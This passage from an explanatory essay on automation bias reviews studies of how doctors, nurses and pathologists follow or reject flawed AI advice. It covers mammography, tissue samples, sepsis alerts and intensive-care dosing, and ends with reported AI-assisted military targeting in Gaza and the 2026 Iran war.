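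A reader who sees no mark apparently assumes there is nothing to find, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid had not announced. One remedy is to make the software mark more. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammogram reading, recommends considering the harm from false negatives when setting the software's thresholds. But a lower threshold also produces more false marks, which the aneurysm readings show can mislead beginners.

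Filippo Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations either before or after the radiologists had formed their own opinion. The order made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted the wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and changed their reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterwards.

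A reader who changes an assessment after seeing AI advice may have checked the image again rather than trusted the AI blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who had changed a category said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When residents changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who makes either change on trust alone has learned nothing new about the breast.

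### Ten seconds for a tissue sample

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how a deadline affects specialists. They recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 small images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with a real neural network's prediction beside each one. In both sessions, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

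Pathologists routinely make this estimate, usually at a glance, because some genetic tests fail if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues used a minimum of 25%, which one common kind of DNA test requires. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

Suppose that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist working alone estimates 22%, which is correct by this standard. In the second session she sees that the network predicts 40%, and she settles on 31%. Her weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

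(31 − 22) / (40 − 22) = 9 / 18 = 0.5.

She moved her answer halfway towards the wrong advice, which changed it from correct to wrong and makes this a negative consultation. A laboratory that relied on her answer would test a sample with too little tumour DNA, and might tell the patient's doctor that a mutation is absent when it is present.

The two measures capture different things. If her estimate had moved only to 24%, the advice would have influenced her, but she would still have been on the correct side of the threshold. If the true figure were 60% and the network's advice had moved her estimate from 60% to 80%, she would have been 20 points too high, but the case would not have counted as a negative consultation.

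| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

With the AI's help and a ten-second limit, the specialists were more accurate on average than they had been alone with no time limit, even though the network was badly wrong on many of the images. A reliance of about a half also does not prove bias. If two independent estimates are equally good, their average is usually better than either, so a person who moves halfway towards such advice is using it well. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

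The result looks worse at the 25% line. In 67 of 560 estimates, participants moved to the network's side of the line. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias. That rate is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the network was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among cases where the pathologist had been right and the network was wrong.

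Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the network. When people estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, their estimates will sometimes fall on different sides of a cutoff by chance. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

### How much the deadline mattered

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the harmful errors larger but not more frequent. They base both findings on only 19 cases with a time limit and 19 without. With so few cases, a rough 95% interval for the change in frequency is about four percentage points either way, so the time limit could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% and the experiment might not have detected it. The average error in these cases grew by 8.4 points, but the errors varied so much that a rough interval for the increase runs from about −4 to 21. The researchers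 treat these figures as descriptive and did not test them statistically.

The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 is better supported, since it uses nearly all of the estimates and was statistically significant. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter report of the experiment, shows a similar rise within the negative consultations, from 0.58 to 0.65.

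Reliance here is a variant of the weight of advice that ignores direction. It divides the size of the change in the estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. If the pathologist in the example had lowered her estimate from 22% to 13%, away from the network's 40%, her weight of advice would be −0.5, but her reliance would be 9 / (9 + 27) = 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, and this measure counts erratic changes as reliance. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the network's prediction. The prediction's coefficient rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it, which also suggests more reliance on the AI under time pressure. This isn't independent proof, because the network's prediction and a fresh look at the tissue both track the true percentage, so they would partly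 agree even if the pathologist ignored the AI.

A deadline therefore seems to make specialists rely slightly more on the machine's advice. The effect is small for such a strict limit, but the time pressure pathologists face usually comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a countdown on each image.

This network was also less opaque in use than one that gives only a score. The screen showed which cells it had detected, along with an example of a cell it had classed as tumour and one it had not. In the interface pictured in the 2024 report, the network had counted 56 tumour cells out of 92, giving a prediction of 61%. A pathologist with a few minutes could check the 92 cells and find the ones it had misjudged, without knowing how it had reached its classifications. She couldn't do that in ten seconds, so in that condition the time limit was a bigger obstacle than the opacity. But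 negative consultations were just as common without a time limit. Pathologists normally do this task by estimating at a glance, and perhaps few of them used the extra time to count.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI, by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance also fell slightly with confidence in the unaided estimate, but rose with confidence in the AI-aided one. Participants were more confident overall with the AI than without it, so a doctor who feels certain after consulting an AI may feel that way partly because its estimate matched hers.

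### Older rates of harmful switching

Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% rate of negative consultations with a range of 6% to 11% from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. The studies they list from that review date from 1999 to 2006, before deep neural networks entered medicine, and mostly concern yes-or-no decisions that do not involve images. If doctors were already abandoning correct answers at about this rate, the opacity of deep neural networks cannot be necessary for it. The match may also be partly luck, because the rate depends on how often the system is wrong and how often the doctors are right to begin with, and both differ from study to study.

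Another often quoted figure is that wrong advice from a decision support system raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues trace this figure to Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which pooled the results of several studies. The 26% measures something different from the 6% to 11%. The wording suggests a relative increase, which would mean that doctors who are wrong in 20 of 100 cases on their own would be wrong in about 25 with bad advice. It does not mean that 26% of doctors follow wrong advice, or that 26% of decisions are wrong.

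### Dermatologists who held back and nurses who agreed

Recent experiments have found widely different levels of reliance on AI among medical staff. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, summarise a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice but mostly trusted their own judgment over either.

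Choudhury and colleagues' own participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, were far more willing to accept AI advice. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, along with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation for each patient, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and did not accept 112 of the 680 correct ones. They found out after each case whether the recommendation was right, so they could have learned that this AI was wrong more than half the time.

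The participants still did better than the machine. They correctly accepted a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one 66% of the time, while accepting everything would have scored 48%. They also gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Many seem to have had some doubt about a recommendation but accepted it anyway. Since nobody diagnosed the patients without the AI, the experiment can't show how many of the accepted errors the participants would have made alone. They came from a paid online panel that did not check their credentials with an employer or licensing body, and most were nurses, whose job seldom includes diagnosis.

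One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit. Participants accepted 189 of 374 wrong recommendations in that set and 185 of 374 in the untimed one. These similar totals don't show that the deadline had no effect, because the sets contained different cases and the people with the deadline happened to be more experienced. The researchers also counted 50 decisions not recorded in time as rejections. Excluding those, participants accepted 54% of wrong recommendations with the limit and 49% without it.

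We would expect this contrast between the dermatologists and the nurses if reliance on advice depends on whether people can judge the case themselves. A dermatologist can compare the advice with her own opinion of a mole, which protects her from bad advice but also makes her slower to take good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) shows that doctors do not always act on good advice. The researchers asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments to look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then showed them the output of an AI that was right every time. Doctors had overlooked a subtle collapse in 339 readings. After seeing the AI's mark, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of these, but not in the other 128.

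A CT scan is a good check because it shows the lung directly, but it takes time and exposes the patient to radiation. In the simulation, the marks led doctors to order many more scans for patients with a collapsed lung, and slightly more for patients without one. The researchers included no cases in which the AI was wrong, so their results don't show how many unnecessary scans doctors would order with a less reliable system.

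Teaching people about AI does not seem to solve the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Why screening with AI can still work

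MASAI, the largest trial that Sánchez reviews, had much more favourable results. Researchers randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The results cover 105,934 women.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
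| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, so they include cancers that the readers missed. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers could conclude from this that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected with AI would never have caused harm.

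MASAI does not refute the experiments on automation bias, because it measured an average over all cases, while they measured what happens when the machine is wrong. Suppose that AI support raises a reader's sensitivity by 10 points on cancers it marks (an invented figure) and lowers it by 32 points on cancers it misses, as in the Nottingham study. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, the overall change is

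0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 32 = 5.8 points in the reader's favour.

If the AI misses three in ten, the reader loses 2.6 points. The reader breaks even when it misses a little under one in four. Experimenters choose cases on which the AI fails because they would otherwise need thousands of mammograms to observe a few dozen failures. This makes the AI's advice more likely to hurt readers' performance in their tests. In a screening programme with a good system, the advice normally helps radiologists overall, even if they are just as suggestible.

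Some women in MASAI may have had a cancer that a radiologist would have caught without the AI. Their cancers would be among the interval cancers in the AI group, but nobody can tell which ones they are. More women had cancers that the AI helped to find. A hospital that changes to a worse system, or whose scanners produce images that the network handles badly, would miss more of the cancers that a radiologist would have caught alone and find fewer extra ones, and the radiologist could not tell this from her screen.

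The form of the advice may also matter. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular spot, because the doctor can easily check the spot by looking at it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study that fits this idea, in which radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. A finished conclusion is harder to check, because checking it requires much the same reasoning as reaching it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez calls his explanation a hypothesis, because the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little.

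### Whether regular use erodes the skill

All of these checks depend on a doctor who could have found the problem herself. One study of colonoscopy suggests that the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about can happen quickly with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspected growths on the live picture, and in 40.4% without it.

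Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without the software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 such procedures (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to waiting for a mark from the AI. But the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences, but it may have been temporary, and nobody has shown that it also occurs in radiologists or pathologists.

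If the loss is real, it makes checking less useful. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a relative drop of about a fifth. In the starting case of the earlier rule, a check caught half of the machine's errors and was just worth making. If the operator's skill dropped by a fifth, she would catch about 40% of them, and the check would prevent a loss of 0.040 but cause a loss of 0.045 by rejecting good advice. She would then do better to follow the machine, which would give her even less practice.

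No one can tell whether this is happening in a department while everyone there works with the AI switched on. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well their doctors perform without the AI and record how often the doctors overrule it. He adds that researchers still have to establish whether these figures give useful warning.

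## Sepsis alerts and treatment advice in intensive care

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It causes about 11 million deaths a year among 49 million cases, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. When fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and more than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

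Some computer systems warn that a patient may have sepsis, and others recommend treatment doses. Hospital staff have often ignored the warnings. In a simulated ward, intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses recommended to them.

### The cost of delay and of error

Boussina and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Vincent Liu and colleagues, who found that each hour of delay before antibiotics added about 0.3 percentage points to mortality in the mildest cases and 1.8 points in septic shock. At that rate, ten minutes spent checking an alert would add about 0.05 points in a mild case and 0.3 points in septic shock. These figures come from hospital records, not an experiment, so patients treated later may have differed in other ways. Even so, a doctor usually has far more time to check a sepsis alert than the pilots over Überlingen had to check TCAS.

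Treating someone for sepsis they don't have can also harm them. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn that strict treatment deadlines can encourage unnecessary antibiotics, and that a fixed volume of fluid can hurt patients with weak hearts or lungs. In one African trial, patients given fluids aggressively had more breathing trouble and died more often. Trials in better-equipped hospitals have found no difference in mortality between giving less fluid and giving more, so doctors have no agreed dose to check a recommendation against.

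Experts can disagree about when a case of sepsis began, which makes it hard to say whether an alert was early. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study in three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

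Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. About 7% of all stays involved sepsis, so a stay with an alert was less than twice as likely as the average stay to involve it. Doctors had given most of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

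Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many that were false or useless. If evaluating a patient took ten minutes (an invented figure), the Michigan staff would have spent more than six hours on evaluations for each patient the model found whose antibiotics were late, while other patients waited. The earlier rule compared checking advice with following it, but people can also ignore an alert. With these figures, a busy nurse might reasonably do so. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to their workload as well as the model.

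Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not useful to hospitals or patients.

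*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives further evidence that the model relied on doctors' suspicions. The model's reported success rate was 87% overall, but fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The article describes these figures as the percentage of patients identified, but they look like AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.

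The first Epic model used logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia researchers chose over neural networks, but Epic kept the formula proprietary. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out that the first model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who could read the formula might have noticed that it raised a patient's score because a colleague had already started treatment, much as a reader of the pneumonia rules noticed the one about asthma.

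Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The second version performed better at every site, although its boosted trees are harder to interpret than the first version's logistic regression.

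Hospitals would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make any alert more likely to be right. The study didn't measure whether the new version saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

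### TREWS and COMPOSER

Two other systems have better evidence of helping patients. TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, was trained on five years of records from three hospitals. It is designed to discount other illnesses that resemble sepsis, and the version described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* alerts staff only after a sign of organ damage. Staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They confirmed these cases after seeing the alert, so some of the confirmations could be commission errors.

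In a 2022 study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, Adams and colleagues found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The study was not randomised, and it compared prompt responses with late or absent ones rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious sepsis, or on wards with more staff, and either could have lowered mortality even without the alert.

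COMPOSER, a deep neural network at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour a patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours. It uses the patient's test results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system marks a case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert if the patient's data are too unlike the training cases. A nurse couldn't make this comparison herself, because she doesn't know which patients the network has learned from.

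When COMPOSER's score for a patient passes a threshold, an emergency nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the main factors behind the score. She can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way or that she will notify a doctor immediately. In earlier tests at this threshold, about four in five alerts were false. In use, nurses still closed only about 6% of alerts without answering, and they answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor, though an answer doesn't prove that the nurse examined the patient. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average and could answer with one click, which may be why the high share of false alerts didn't cause obvious fatigue.

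Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before San Diego introduced the alerts with 1,152 treated in the five months afterwards. Mortality with the alerts was 9.5%, while their statistical model predicted 11.4% without them. The difference of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 lives. But actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. This is plausible, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter, but the study included no hospital without alerts for comparison. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two emergency departments. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients who received treatment after a false alert.

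| System | Type of model | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version (Michigan, 2021) | Logistic regression | 33% | 12% |
| Epic, second version (four systems) | Boosted trees | 60%, set by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| TREWS | Machine learning on changes over time | 82% | 38% of those evaluated |
| COMPOSER | Deep neural network | 80%, set in advance | 20% |

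The studies defined sepsis differently, so the rows in the table can't be ranked against each other. They do show that a model's opacity is a poor guide to which alerts to believe.

Few randomised trials have tested sepsis alerts. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 patients, in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths. In another, at a single hospital, patients whose staff saw the first Epic score spent more days alive and out of hospital. If the second result holds up, even a mediocre model can help when staff respond well. A later trial in Thailand randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without machine-learning alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with alerts received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% of the others. This is direct evidence that the alerts sped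 up treatment, though faster treatment does not guarantee fewer deaths.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). The original version sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and doses into 25 combinations of the two treatments, and did not use a deep network.

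The method is reinforcement learning, which looks for the choices that lead to the highest total reward. Here the reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The program estimates a value Q for giving dose a to a patient in state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state],

where r is any reward received at that step and γ is a number, at most 1, that discounts later rewards. The average covers patients in the records who were in state s and received dose a. Repeating the calculation carries the final reward back to earlier decisions, and the program then recommends the dose with the highest value.

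The result is a table of 750 × 25 = 18,750 values. Anyone with the table can read an entry, but the table is still opaque at the bedside because a state is only a cluster of patients with similar measurements and has no name a doctor would recognise.

A program that learns from records is also limited to the information in them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example in which missing information about a patient's fluid balance leads a program to recommend more fluid, although the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. The doctor can catch that mistake without knowing anything about Q.

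Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician for dangerous advice before anyone used it on patients. They defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors had made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for such choices, the number fell to 18,929. Some of the doctors' choices may have been sensible for reasons missing from the records, so these counts don't prove that the program is safer than doctors. The researchers call the original version a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is.

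### Giving doctors unsafe advice

Nagendran and colleagues first tested how the AI Clinician's advice affected 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. The doctors saw some cases without advice and others with either other doctors' doses, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation and a list of the factors that had influenced it most. When they saw the AI's recommendation alone, their fluid doses differed from those prescribed without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. Adding the list made no clear difference, as the average was then 85. Nobody knew the correct doses, so the experiment could not show whether the advice made prescriptions better or worse.

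In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, prescribed doses, then saw a recommendation and could change the prescription. The researchers wrote the recommendations instead of using the AI Clinician's. They made two of the six recommendations each doctor saw deliberately unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses. The doctors had no deadline and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients.

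Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's summary gives the rejection rate for unsafe advice as 92%, but that figure includes cases in which doctors only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In a real hospital, the senior colleague would probably have caught the error, if one was available.

In the earlier rule's terms, d was 0.83 and f was 0.29. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, this check would be worth making only when more than about 26% of the advice was unsafe, even before counting delay. But following unsafe advice can do more harm, because an extreme dose can kill, while a doctor who rejects a safe dose gives her own, which is usually safe too. If following unsafe advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting safe advice, the threshold falls to about 3%.

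Doctors did not always ignore the recommendations they stopped. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, and doctors changed their vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what they had prescribed. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. These attempts persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had wanted to stop.

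### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Festor and colleagues report that doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice.

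The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the most important patient data, and the past cases that most influenced the advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Since every doctor saw all four explanations, the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them.

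### An expected dose

The doctors probably caught the unsafe doses because they already had a dose in mind. They had examined the patient and prescribed before seeing the advice, so they could see that a dangerous recommendation was far from their own. That would also explain why they didn't go back to the chart, since they could reject the recommendation without understanding how a machine might have reached it.

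An opaque sepsis score is harder to check than a recommended vasopressor dose, because a doctor has no expected score to compare it with. The alert is also most useful when she hasn't suspected sepsis. To check it, she has to examine the patient and perhaps order tests, and the early signs may still be ambiguous. A wrong vasopressor dose is also easier to notice after treatment starts. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it.

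A doctor's own expectation is only a rough check on the advice, though. In the eye-tracking group, the fluid dose a doctor first chose differed from the average for all the doctors by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour. Advice that was wrong by 100 millilitres an hour would look like ordinary disagreement between colleagues. A doctor who relied on her own expectation would also reject an unusual dose that was better than normal practice, because it would look like an error.

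Doctors are probably also less able to spot bad advice in complicated cases, where they are less sure what to give. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considered possible AI advice for a sepsis patient. They were sceptical about using it for routine first steps, but more open to it for continuing fluids and choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to generalise from, but if they acted on this preference, they would consult the machine on the decisions where they were least able to spot a bad dose.

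## AI-assisted military targeting in Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

An officer approving an air strike has usually never seen the target, whereas an intensive-care doctor has the patient in front of her and can compare a recommended dose with the one she had in mind. The officer knows the target from satellite images, intercepted calls and database entries, and increasingly from software that sorts this material before it reaches him. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most of the details come from unnamed officials speaking to journalists, so they are less certain than the results of the medical trials.

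### How software proposes a target

A decision-support system for targeting helps people choose what to attack but does not fire a weapon. It may use satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and older intelligence records. The software can spot vehicles in the images, link records about the same person or building, or score how closely someone resembles known fighters. It then proposes targets, often with coordinates and an order of priority. Staff should confirm that each target has been correctly identified and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander decides whether to strike. Armed forces call the sequence, from finding a target to hitting it, the kill chain.

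The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, grew out of a narrower tool. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that the project began with software that classified objects in drone footage. A colonel on the project then pushed for an AI-enabled digital map of the whole battlefield, which was controversial within his own team.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits that definition. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer approved does not, even if software suggested the coordinates and the officer looked at them for only three seconds. Although the two are legally distinct, how much they differ in practice depends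 on what the officer could find out before approving the coordinates.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's investigation of a program of the same name that the Israeli army had reportedly used to pick out suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender learned from data about known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and their homes for possible air strikes.

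The Conversation describes two other programs that +972 reported. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the military when someone Lavender had marked returned home, often to his family. If both accounts are right, wrongly marking one person could lead to a strike that killed his whole household.

The army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The rest had only loose connections to an armed group, or none. This check is the source of the 10% error rate that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) and many others have repeated. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The rate may not have held, since one officer told +972 that the totals kept changing with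 how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

Before authorising a strike, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described personally spending about 20 seconds on each target. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., possibly the same officer, who spoke of "just a few seconds" and said that staff had done other checks at first.

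Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth its delay, this one was nearly worthless. It was quick, but it could catch only cases in which Lavender had marked a woman. It would have missed a man who shared a name with a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone. A better check would have taken longer. At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, roughly a day's work for 20 officers on ten-hour shifts. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), the same officers would have needed a month. That delay matters to an army in a hurry, but it has to be weighed against the deaths of people with no part in the fighting.

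The Israeli military disputes +972's account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, the military also denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Logs of how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not released any.

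It is also unclear whether Lavender was a neural network. The army reportedly did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone, so Lavender's opacity was probably not the main obstacle to checking. An officer could have listened to more of a suspect's calls without understanding how Lavender had produced the suspect's score.

### The first day of the Iran war

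The US military acknowledges using AI in the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven software was generating and prioritising targets. Military Times, citing the Post, says the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when more than 1,000 targets were hit.

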